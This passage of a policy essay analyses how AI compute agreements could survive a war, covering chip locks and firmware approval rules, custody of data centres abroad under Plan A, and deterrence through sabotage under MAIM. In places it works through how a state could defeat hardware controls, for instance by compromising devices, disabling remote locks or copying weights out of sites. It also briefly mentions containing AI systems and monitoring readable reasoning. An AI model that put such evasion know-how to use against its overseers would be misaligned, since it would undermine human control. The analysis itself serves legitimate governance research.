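The harder problem is who issues the licence. If a state licenses its own chips, the requirement does not restrain it. If a rival issues the licences, the rival can switch off hospital systems as well as weapons research, and few governments would accept that. A training ceiling is easier to accept because it does not affect everyday uses.

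Another option is to limit the links between chips. Guarantee processors would share encryption keys only within small approved groups, so chips in different groups could not read each other's data. Dividing the 100,000 chips in the example into groups of 16 would create 6,250 clusters, each of which would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP by itself. The guarantee processor would not have to work out what the chips were computing. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, would take about 3 percent of an H100's computing power. The main threat to this approach is progress in distributed training, which lets developers train models across poorly connected groups of chips.

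A location lock disables a chip unless it can show that it is close enough to a trusted server. The chip and the server exchange messages, and the time the reply takes indicates how far apart they are. This measurement is usually accurate only to the level of a country. The lock could help against smuggling, and it might disable chips that an army took home from a captured data centre. But it would not restrain the state in the example, because that state's chips are where they are supposed to be.

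### Who can change the rules

The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), distinguishes two kinds of agreement. Under a verification-based agreement, the chips produce evidence that their owners are complying, and other states retaliate if the evidence stops, but nothing prevents a breach. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the rules. Only the second kind is a physical safeguard, though Aarne and Petrie suspect that the first might be more stable.

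In the basic ruleset design, a small group of major states or blocs act as approvers. The factory installs each approver's public key in the guarantee processor. The processor accepts new firmware, including any new rules, only if every approver has signed it, so any one of them can veto a change.

Each update also expires after a set period, such as three months, and the chip then locks down unless it receives a new update or an extension. Without the expiry, an owner could avoid stricter rules by continuing to run the old firmware. But expiry would also let any approver threaten to shut down the others' chips by refusing to sign, so Aarne and Petrie allow some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, to extend the current firmware. They also consider letting a single approver do it, but an approver could then sign stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for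 its own data centres.

An expired chip could keep running a baseline of computation that is always permitted, rather than lock down completely. This baseline might include any work on a small cluster with slow outside connections, and specific tasks that authorities have approved as safe, such as running a particular model. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The baseline would be very hard to build into early versions, because nobody could force owners to install a fix if it had a loophole.

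Petrie and colleagues also describe a looser arrangement called a binding commitment. Two rival states each lock their own chips to a set of rules for a fixed term. Each renews before the term ends, so a failure to renew serves as a warning. The states don't need a shared process for making rules, but the arrangement is weaker in a long war because the chips become unrestricted when the commitment expires, whereas chips under a ruleset shut down when it expires.

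### A war between two approving states

Suppose states A and B are the only approvers, each has 100,000 chips with FlexHEG, and the rules cap training at 10^24 FLOP. State A then starts a war and expels the inspectors.

On day 1, every chip works as it did the day before. Both states can run their existing models to plan operations, write software or sort intelligence. If A's engineers start a large training run, it reaches the ceiling and stops after about three hours, at the speed the MIRI draft assumes. Neither state can raise the ceiling without the other's signature. But A does gain uninterrupted access to its own chips, and its engineers can begin work on the enclosures. If A chose the date of the war, it probably attacked just after an update to give its engineers the full three months.

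What happens at expiry depends on the rule for extensions:

| Rule | Result if A or B refuses to sign |
|---|---|
| Either state can extend alone | The other state signs, and chips on both sides can keep running under the old ceiling |
| A majority must sign, with A and B the only approvers | Every chip locks down, because a majority of two is two |
| A majority must sign, with a neutral third approver | The third state decides whether the chips keep running |
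| Expired chips revert to a baseline | Both sides keep small clusters and approved tasks |

Under the majority rule with two approvers, a refusal shuts down the refusing state's chips too. Refusing is therefore most attractive to the side that would lose less, perhaps because it has fewer chips or relies on them less. A state that had secretly unlocked its own chips before the war would lose nothing, so the rule would reward the side that had cheated more successfully. Aarne and Petrie warn that an approver could find a way around the limits and then disable everyone else's hardware by withholding its signature.

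B could not easily keep its own chips running while shutting down A's. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, a chip checks the signatures against the firmware, not against its own identity, so an extension that B issued for itself would also work for A if A got a copy. If the parties added licences for individual chips, B could cut off A alone, provided A had agreed to depend on B's signature.

Letting a single approver extend the expiry date looks like the best rule for a war between two states. The ceiling stays in place, and neither side can use the expiry date against the other. This rule makes cheating easier in peacetime, though Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which firmware they are running.

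Under any of these rules, the approvers are unlikely to agree on new firmware while they are fighting. Without agreement, they could not repair a security flaw that one side discovered or lower the ceiling as algorithms improved. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after two years of war a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 when the war began.

### Leaving by building new chips

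Aarne and Petrie regard this persistence as one of the main advantages of a ruleset, because no party can rewrite the rules alone and so none can suddenly leave the agreement. The claim depends on whether the locks can hold against a state that owns the chips and has months to work on them.

They make an exception for states that can manufacture their own AI chips. Such a state could leave gradually by producing chips without the guarantee processor, which they expect would give the others time to react. The others could respond with talks or sanctions in peacetime, but in a war the obvious response is to attack the factory, if the other side can reach it.

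Aarne and Petrie point out that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and suggest that the parties could spread production so that none ever does. China's growing chip industry would make that harder.

### Overseeing production

A state might also defeat the limit at the factory by building a secret weakness into some of the chips. Its rival worries that the guarantee processor contains a hidden switch that would let an enemy turn off the rival's chips in wartime.

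One answer to both fears is to use two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and have the device lock if their outputs differ. A hidden switch in one could still stop the chip, but a weakness in only one would not free the chip from its limits. Each bloc could also design the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not have one bloc make the guarantee processor for the other's chips, because that bloc could hide a means of restricting its rival.

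Representatives of each bloc would watch the production lines. Separate facilities would each test a random share of the finished processors. Customers would also receive a random selection, so a state that had corrupted one batch could not arrange to buy it.

Inspectors would then take a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000, and examine them thoroughly, with detailed imaging of the circuits. If p is the share they sample and n is the number of compromised devices, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

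1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1,000 devices are compromised and inspectors sample 1 in 1,000, the chance of catching at least one is 63 percent. That chance rises above 99 percent with 5,000 compromised devices and falls to about 10 percent with 100. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a compromised device when they examine one.

Sampling therefore works best against secret training of large models, the kind of cheating that matters most here, because such training takes thousands of chips. It offers almost no protection against model theft. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system.

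### How much of this exists

Some of the parts exist. In April 2025, IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines, were selling four security devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware. Their enclosures respond to tampering, but engineers would have to adapt them to the size and heat of AI chips. Nvidia had released an early version of confidential computing, which protects data during processing and can provide evidence of what software is running, but it worked only within a single machine. There was also a FlexHEG prototype that took detailed measurements of power use, but it was far from the full design.

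A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware by how close they were to use. It rated on-chip compute metering, the category that includes FlexHEG's operation counting, as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari found that the mechanisms treaties need most were also the least mature. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they can be tampered with through the firmware. Ansari's ratings rest on published work, so they would miss any secret government project, and Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of American ones.

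The published timetables make it unlikely that a complete system was ready by late 2026. Petrie and Aarne thought that a project costing between $10 million and $100 million could lead to deployment in two to four years if the new parts fitted easily into existing hardware. Even a project started when their report appeared, in April 2025, would have finished in April 2027 at the earliest. Ansari cites a slower estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop the technology and another four years for it to spread widely enough. If the firms started in December 2026, it would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

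### Chips without the lock

Until then, and for some years afterwards, states would own many ordinary AI chips. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips, much like the register in the MIRI draft, based on chipmakers' records and government registries. They expect it to find most of the chips, though a government could pressure its companies to falsify their records.

The parties could then recall some of the chips and retrofit them. Technicians could replace the network interface controller, add a guarantee processor in a spare expansion slot, or seal a whole tray or rack of chips inside one enclosure. Retrofitting would be quicker than waiting for new designs, but an owner might separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one.

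The parties could wait for the remaining chips to become obsolete. Petrie and Aarne estimate, using data from the research institute Epoch AI, that old chips stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation appears. This happens because the industry has been making new chips so quickly that the old ones become a small share of the total. A cap or halt on production would keep the total stock smaller, but it would also delay the replacement of ordinary chips with locked ones, so the two safeguards partly work against each other.

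Even a small share of unlocked chips would help a state that wanted to break out. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 chips in the example had no lock. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, they could pass 10^24 FLOP in two to three days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them about eight months, while all 100,000 could do it in 12 days. Locking 95 percent of the chips would therefore give the other side several more months, with the delay depending on how many chips were left unlocked.

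Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming graphics cards, some of which are nearly as powerful as data centre chips. They reason that intelligence agencies would notice a state or large company buying them up. A government at war could requisition the cards openly, though it would still have to connect them into a working cluster.

If the parties could not retrofit the older data centre chips, they could scrap them under supervision or move them somewhere their owner could not quickly reach.

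## The case for placing compute outside its owner's control

If the 100,000 chips in the hypothetical war were in another country, their owner could still abandon the agreement on the first day of the war, but it would then have to send an army to seize them or race without them. Supporters of this approach assume that a country at war will want to race, so they try to make sure it can't keep the compute it would need. American officials proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear plants in 1946.

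### Nuclear plants under international ownership

In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, chaired a committee on controlling atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, led the five consultants it appointed, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came out that March.

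The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium mines, and own and run the plants that made material fit for bombs. States and companies could do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. The consultants rejected the obvious alternative, a ban on bombs with inspectors to check each country's plants. The same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material, so the inspectors would have to judge what the owner intended, and rivals would still compete to have the best plants.

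Ownership by the authority also makes cheating easier to recognise. If only the authority may run such a plant, any plant run by a nation is a violation, and nobody has to prove what the nation meant to use it for.

The report proposed spreading the authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, because a few guards could not stop the army of the country around them. A state that seized those on its soil would gain no decisive lead, since other states would have similar plants on theirs. The seizure would also be a clear warning, and the plan was meant to provide warnings early enough for other states to respond, alone or together.

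For AI, this arrangement would preserve a balance between rivals but would not prevent a race. Suppose an international body ran 200,000 chips, half of them in each of two rival states. If war broke out and each state seized the chips on its territory, both would begin with 100,000, already installed and powered. Neither would be ahead, which removes one motive for breaking the agreement, but each would have what it needed to race the other.

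### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The financier Bernard Baruch, chosen by President Truman, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority and added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working.

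Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls separately. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had an arsenal, whereas Gromyko's required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Losing the veto also mattered to the Soviet Union, because Washington could usually count on a majority at the United Nations.

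The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved little because the Soviet Union could still block the approach in the Security Council. The talks stalled, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

Historians disagree about whether a more generous offer could have succeeded. Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, and even if the Americans had handed over every plant, they would still have been the only people who had built one. Custody of AI compute raises the same problem of who gives up what first. The leading state has to give up control of most of its chips, while the follower has to stop trying to catch up and trust an arrangement that the leader may dominate.

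### Who would hold the building, the power, the keys and the weights

A company that trains AI models usually controls the data centre, its power supply, the model weights, and the cryptographic keys that protect them. Under custody, different parties control these, and what a state gains from seizing a site depends on which of these assets are there. The table shows a likely division for each design, though negotiators could choose others.

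| Design | Building and power | Keys | Weights | What a seizure would yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An international body runs the large data centres | The body owns the building; the host state supplies power | The body, perhaps in another country | The body or its customers, encrypted | A working cluster for the host state, but no usable model if the keys are elsewhere |
| States develop AI in one joint project | The project, using the host state's power | The member states jointly | The project | The chips and possibly the world's strongest model |
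| A third country hosts the chips | The host state or a local company | The owner | The owner, encrypted | Chips for the host state or an invading army |
| Several states share cryptographic control | The owner | Each state holds part of a key | The owner, encrypted | Nothing new, since the owner already has the chips and must get past the lock |

Putting an international body in control of the compute comes closest to the 1946 plan. The host state could stop the body's work by cutting the power, without entering the building. To race, the host would have to seize the site and keep it running. Encryption would protect the models stored there, but ordinary chips will run any software, so the host could train its own model.

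A joint project would be a more valuable target. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. If it succeeded, the most capable model and the people who understood it best would be in one organisation. In a war between members, the host could seize the site, and researchers from every side would take home what they had learned. Backup copies in several countries would prevent a monopoly, but each of those countries could then seize the copy it hosted.

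Hosting in a third country is simpler because the owner keeps its property and its models. It works as long as the host stays neutral and can protect the site. A strong belligerent might invade a weak host, and a host that joined the war would acquire a data centre for its own side.

Shared cryptographic control can leave the chips where they are. It relies on secret sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To split a key K so that any two of three states can recover it, a computer picks a random number a and forms the line

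f(x) = K + ax.

State A receives f(1), state B receives f(2) and a neutral state receives f(3). If the key K is 5 and the slope a is 3, their shares are 8, 11 and 14. Any two shares determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is the key. One share fits any number of lines. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

The parties have to choose how many shares are needed to unlock a model. If every state must contribute, each has a veto. If two of three are enough, two allies can unlock the model against the wishes of the third. A chip also has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a site in daily use holds a readable copy protected only by the chip's enclosure. Secret sharing is therefore better at keeping a belligerent from a stored model than from one that was running when the war began.

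### Plan A

Reciprocal siting, which places each rival's compute where the other could easily attack it, is central to Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). Plan A also aims to track 98.5 percent of chips. *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Tremlett (2026), who opened a forum thread of the same title, attributes the work to Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo.

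According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments first locate the chips, then move them to licensed data centres that each other's auditors can inspect. The

 post's author contributed some of the scenario's text. Unlike the 1946 report, the plan has no central authority. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, explain that regulation would remain national and every country could check on the rest.

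Under the deal, the United States builds its new compute in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. The United States could not defend a data centre in Mongolia against China, but it could wreck the hardware as its staff left. China would be in the same position in Canada. The paper calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, describes how the chips would also need regular permission from the other side. American chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States.

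If the deal broke down, both states would fall back on agreed reserves of chips in "cold storage". The reserves would be small enough to be less dangerous than the compute abroad, and each state's share would reflect the balance before the deal. The reserves might also include the weights of models built to strict safety standards, and specialised chips with such a model permanently built in.

Both the United States and China could have reason to destroy an American data centre in Mongolia. If the United States broke the deal and kept training models there, China would withhold its messages and attack the site. If China moved to seize the data centre, the United States would destroy it. An American government has no such reason to destroy chips in Texas, where it can expect to keep them.

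### Why the sites are near the rival

One of the plan's authors defends the choice of Mongolia and Canada by arguing that if the sites were further from the opponent, the two sides would be more likely to fight over the data centres, and one of them would have a better chance of capturing and holding its own. It would also be more likely that neither side would destroy the other's compute, because the attack would take more resources.

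Sites next to the rival avoid most of this. The owner knows it will lose them, so it has little to gain by fighting, and it can destroy them itself without a bombing. In this argument, both sides benefit because each loses the new compute and returns to an agreed starting point.

Placing compute abroad addresses a weakness of inspected sites at home, which a well-defended state can take over. It works less well against a state that expects to win quickly near the site. Forethought suggests that a defector might disrupt the enemy's forces and fly in troops to hold its data centres for a few days, and proposes keeping each owner's military out of the host country and the surrounding area.

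Deciding where to place data centres would be harder with more than two powers. If Europe reached the frontier of AI, some of its data centres might be placed within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Forethought points out that the United States could then destroy only part of Europe's compute by itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest.

### Why the plan allows more compute

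Plan A is an agreement meant to slow AI down, but Forethought estimates that it would let the world's AI compute grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and roughly another hundredfold by 2040. The plan allows some progress so that more capable AI systems can help with safety research. It favors getting that progress from additional chips rather than better algorithms, because inspectors can count and guard chips, while algorithms are information and leak easily to secret projects.

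Plentiful compute would also let developers choose safer methods that are less efficient. For example, a model that reasons in readable text is easier to monitor than one that reasons in internal codes people cannot follow. If the readable model needs more computation to do the same work, developers could use the extra chips to run it.

The authors accept that this creates what they call "dry tinder": compute that would make a race faster and harder to control if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. If compute grows by a factor G, the speed-up is then

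S = 5^(log₁₀ G).

For the hundredfold growth by 2033, S is 25, and a process that would have taken a year takes about two weeks. For the ten-thousandfold growth by 2040, S is 625, and the same process takes about 14 hours. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and the formula extrapolates one rough estimate over a huge range, so the exact times are unreliable. But even a much weaker effect would make a failure to destroy the chips more dangerous in 2040 than in 2030.

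Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, which is to ban new compute at first and let AI improve slowly through software. If that proved too dangerous, governments could build more data centres later. A government that built the hardware first and then found it could not reliably destroy it would have to scrap enormously valuable property to change course. The drawback of Forethought's approach is that software improvements leak. As a wartime safeguard, it still seems safer, because a country at war cannot seize data centres that nobody has built.

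### How long the deal might last

The authors do not expect the agreement to be permanent. One of them reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. Friedman gives the figure as roughly 48 percent in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

If the risk were the same every year, a 50 percent chance of failure over ten years would mean about 6.7 percent a year, and 19 percent within the first three years. By then, compute would have grown a hundredfold. The estimate covers more than war, including a deal that survives on paper while governments stop enforcing it, so it is a poor guide to how likely the plan is to face a country at war. But it explains why the authors put so much effort into planning for the failure of their own agreement.

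Past treaties suggest the estimate is not too pessimistic. Astral Codex Ten notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, ran into trouble over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. It concludes that an AI deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

### Getting the hosts and rivals to agree

Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. Each would have to accept foreign data centres fitted for demolition, on land that a great power would in principle be allowed to attack. Either could demand money, access to the models or a security guarantee, and a later government could reverse the decision.

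Canada, which hosts the Chinese data centres, is a NATO ally of the United States. If it joined the war, its police could enter the data centres before the staff had destroyed anything. Mongolia, which hosts the American ones, borders only Russia and China. American equipment would have to cross the territory or airspace of one of them, and Mongolia imports part of its electricity from both. Even in peacetime, China could therefore delay equipment or restrict electricity for the American sites without breaking into a building.

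The rivals would need persuading as well. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the plan half a deal because it has no procedure for settling disputes before one side destroys the other's compute. In one episode of the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping resolve a disagreement over a training method by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other. According to the essay, neither government is likely to put its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would significantly improve on the status quo. The outcome may be better, but that does not give either government a reason to sign first.

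### When demolition fails

A reliable demolition system has to survive sabotage and work within minutes, possibly years after it is installed. Suppose a state keeps 100,000 chips at ten equal sites, each with a 95 percent chance of destroying its hardware. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. If one fails, 10,000 chips survive. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months, compared with 12 days for the full stock. The captor would have much less capability than the original owner had, but could still race.

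Under this design, the country most likely to capture the chips would usually be the rival that controls the permission they need to run. If China captured American chips in Mongolia intact, for example, it could authorize their use itself. To prevent this, the chips would need a second lock controlled by the United States. Running the site would then require permission from both countries, so either could shut it down.

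The owner might also disable the remote lock from inside the site. Forethought warns that a defector could do this secretly before revealing its intentions. China would then have to destroy the site by force, and each day of delay would give the defector more computation.

### What happens to the weights

Destroying a data centre does not recover a model that someone has already copied. In Forethought's scenario, the defector would undermine the verification equipment, then run a secret intelligence explosion while repeatedly copying the weights and research results out of the site. By the time the rival attacked, the defector would have a head start in rebuilding.

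Plan A tries to prevent this with tight security around the data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, the outside connections would be so slow that sending a model's weights over them would take decades, and guards would search people for portable drives. A one-terabyte model would take 20 years to send at about 13 kilobits per second, which is slower than an old dial-up modem. A link that slow could serve very few customers. To serve more, the models would have to be much larger than one terabyte, or the site would need a way to send out a lot of useful output without leaking the weights.

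These precautions were also designed partly to contain the AI systems inside, and they rely on the owner's cooperation. A government that decided to break out could order its own guards to let the drives through, so the rival's inspectors would have to control the exits too. An outsider who captured the site would have more trouble reading the data if the keys were elsewhere and the chips cleared their memory on shutdown.

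### Unequal reserves

After the demolition, each side would race with whatever it held in reserve, so the size of the reserves sets the real wartime limit. The proposal does not specify that size. Its scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. If the parties put 1 percent of them into cold storage, the reserves would hold 2 million.

Forethought says that the reserves would be split according to the shares held before the deal, with 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else. Out of 2 million, the United States would have 1.6 million and China 160,000. Even China's reserve would be larger than the whole stock in the hypothetical war. Unless the reserves were very small or had built-in limits, each party would still have enough compute to train forbidden models.

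The division also affects who would be willing to carry out the destruction. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's working compute by 2040 and China has 20 percent, a ratio of less than two to one. If both lost their sites abroad and fell back on the reserves, the ratio would become ten to one. China would therefore weaken its own position by punishing an American breach, while an American government that thought it was losing its lead might welcome a breakdown. Equal reserves would remove this incentive, but the United States would then give up its advantage permanently, the kind of concession Friedman expects Washington to reject.

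A government would weigh more than relative compute. The LessWrong essay describes a scenario in which China triggers the destruction because its economy depends less on AI chips than the American one does. Losing the same amount of hardware could therefore weaken one country more than the other. Whether this would tempt either side to strike first is a separate problem.

Forethought worries most that a government would decide not to destroy the compute at all. The losses would be immediate and would extend beyond data centres, because a defector with intact chip factories and a large robot workforce could soon replace the destroyed compute. Plan A therefore places factories and robots in zones that the rival can also destroy. By the later years of the scenario, those zones contain most of the physical economy, and companies would lobby hard to save them.

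That objection is strongest in peacetime, when the injured side still has trade and normal relations to protect. A state already under attack has fewer reasons to spare enemy data centres next to its border. It would still hesitate if its own sites abroad were intact and useful to the war effort, because it would almost certainly lose them if it attacked.

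## The case for warning and retaliation instead of physical barriers

A large industrial state fighting for its survival can eventually get past almost any barrier. It can build chip factories, break the locks on its chips or send an army to recover a data centre abroad. On this view, an agreement should put less effort into barriers and more into early warning, so that each side learns what the other is building early enough to respond. That would also cost less, because nobody would have to scrap working chips or seal them in self-destructing enclosures, and governments already spy on their rivals and prepare cyberattacks without asking permission.

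### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that any major power would act to stop a rival from building an AI system that could dominate it, and could do so because AI projects are easy to sabotage. If every state expects sabotage, a bid for dominance looks much less attractive.

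Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage would work. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

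The attacks form an escalation ladder. MIRI's critique *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists the steps as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest gives the rival a chance to back down and may make the rest unnecessary.

The scheme depends on detecting a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and his co-authors would watch above all for an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human help. They also want states to build big data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer civilians. They would discourage states from hardening their projects so heavily that rivals would see it as a drastic escalation.

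The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents wrote that a destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". Hendrycks and Khoja later said that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the attack comes before the rival finishes its project. They compared it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

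A model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why the timing matters. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it fails and I the cost of trying. A state attacks only if it values success at more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, the threshold is 102 when π is 0.5, and 910 when π is 0.1. It is therefore very hard to tempt anyone into attacking an enemy whose weapons can survive the attack. In the model, there is no such protection in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, because the loser cannot strike back effectively once the leader has an AGI that obeys it. Any response has to come before then, so MAIM depends heavily on good intelligence gathering.

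### Red lines and the limits of sabotage

Critics doubt that states would have good enough intelligence about their rivals' AI projects. A missile launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. It might also hide the work underground or spread it over many sites. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but without inspectors a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

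The sabotage might also achieve little. Developers watch their training runs closely and can restore an earlier copy of a model if someone corrupts it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, only more slowly. A few war games are weak evidence, but they suggest that informed players expect sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it.

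Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, question whether the threat of sabotage gives a state an incentive to give up its AI project. The state loses the project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well try to complete it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a rival willing to try would still have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They think most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, whereas their critic David Abecassis fears it could take days or weeks. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. They add that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make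 any race dangerous, with or without MAIM.

That last point answers the charge that MAIM creates the instability, but it does not show that sabotage would stop a determined state. The exchange mostly supports the claim that sabotage would cause delay, which the physical safeguards also offer.

Some researchers would rather make rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might convince adversaries that it would not use an AI advantage to dominate them, which could be enough to avert a preventive war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient. This conflicts directly with MAIM, because a threat to attack data centres deters less when they are more likely to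 survive the attack.

### Once the parties are already fighting

In peacetime, the least believable part of MAIM is that anyone would carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than such a response. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise says it is hard to imagine a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something seemingly harmless, especially while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction.

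War removes part of this difficulty, because an attack on a data centre is then one attack among many. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, recommends that Washington prepare to sabotage a Chinese AGI project. He would start with cyberattacks, because they might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and bomb the project only as a last resort. That order makes less sense between countries already bombing each other. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, which reports his proposal, also mentions that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres and disrupted American military systems.

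But a threat that is easier to carry out may also deter less. Suppose a state gains G if its project succeeds, pays C to attempt it and suffers an additional punishment P for trying. If sabotage stops the project with probability q, the state goes ahead when

(1 − q)G > C + P.

With G at 100, C at 10, P at 40 and q at 0.6, the expected gain of 40 is less than the cost of 50, so the state holds back. Once the state is at war, it has already suffered most of the punishment, so P is lower. If P falls to 5, the cost falls to 15 and the state goes ahead. Sabotage would then have to succeed more than 85 percent of the time to deter it, and even more often if winning the war raised G.

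MIRI also distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that it would fail, from deterrence by punishment. Denial remains possible in war and could even become stronger, since the enemy no longer has to hold back. Its strength then depends on whether missiles can get through. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable. In the hypothetical war, the rival could bomb the 100,000 chips on the first day because their owner has declared where they are. MAIM would then no longer be a deterrent, and the declared locations would serve as a list of targets.

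### A bargain over warning

States could also agree to warn each other. In an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, Daley calls reciprocal warning a weaker bargain than a cap, but still a useful one. Both sides could keep developing AI and would only have to give up some secrecy. In return, neither would be caught unprepared.

His test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The parties would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

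Daley thinks the bargain is plausible if both sides expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to last. Each side must also have more to lose from an emergency race than to gain from concealment. If a lead could become permanent, the leader would refuse to give the warning that the follower wants. This is a serious limitation, because a state that believes a lead could be permanent is also the most likely to race in a war.

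Better verification doesn't necessarily make agreement easier. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Underground tests and earthquakes sometimes looked alike on seismographs. Inspectors could check which had occurred, but they could also spy. The two countries failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

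AI has a similar problem. Daley places AI data centres between missile silos, which are large and easy to tell from other buildings, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Inspectors can find data centres fairly easily, but the same chips may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, an inspector might examine how the chips connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. The inspector could then also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are, which would be useful to an enemy in a war.

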